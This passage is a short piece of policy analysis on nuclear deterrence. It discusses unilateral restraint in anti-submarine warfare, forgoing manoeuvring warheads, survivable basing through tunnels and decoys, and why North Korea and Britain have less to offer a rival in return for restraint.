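A state can also restrain itself without a treaty. Stefanick cites a suggestion that the United States consider limiting anti-submarine warfare against Chinese missile submarines to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation. China would have trouble confirming such limits, because American submarines could operate undetected. American officials could at least stop talking about attacking the bastions, but they could easily start again.

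Rivals could observe limits on weapons more easily than limits on tracking. The United States could choose not to build nuclear warheads that steer towards new coordinates as they descend. Without them, destroying a launcher moving in open country might take about 24 warheads instead of one, however good the satellites were. Rivals could watch American missile tests for such manoeuvres, but they could not detect a secret design that had never been flown.

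A state can make its basing more survivable without trusting its rival. Tunnels and decoys can make the rival less willing to strike first, and they don't require additional warheads, which the rival might see as preparation to attack.

Some countries can protect their forces from tracking better than others. China has mountains and money to draw on, but North Korea has little room to move its launchers, and Britain has only four missile submarines. North Korea and Britain would benefit more from a rival's restraint, but they have less to offer in return.
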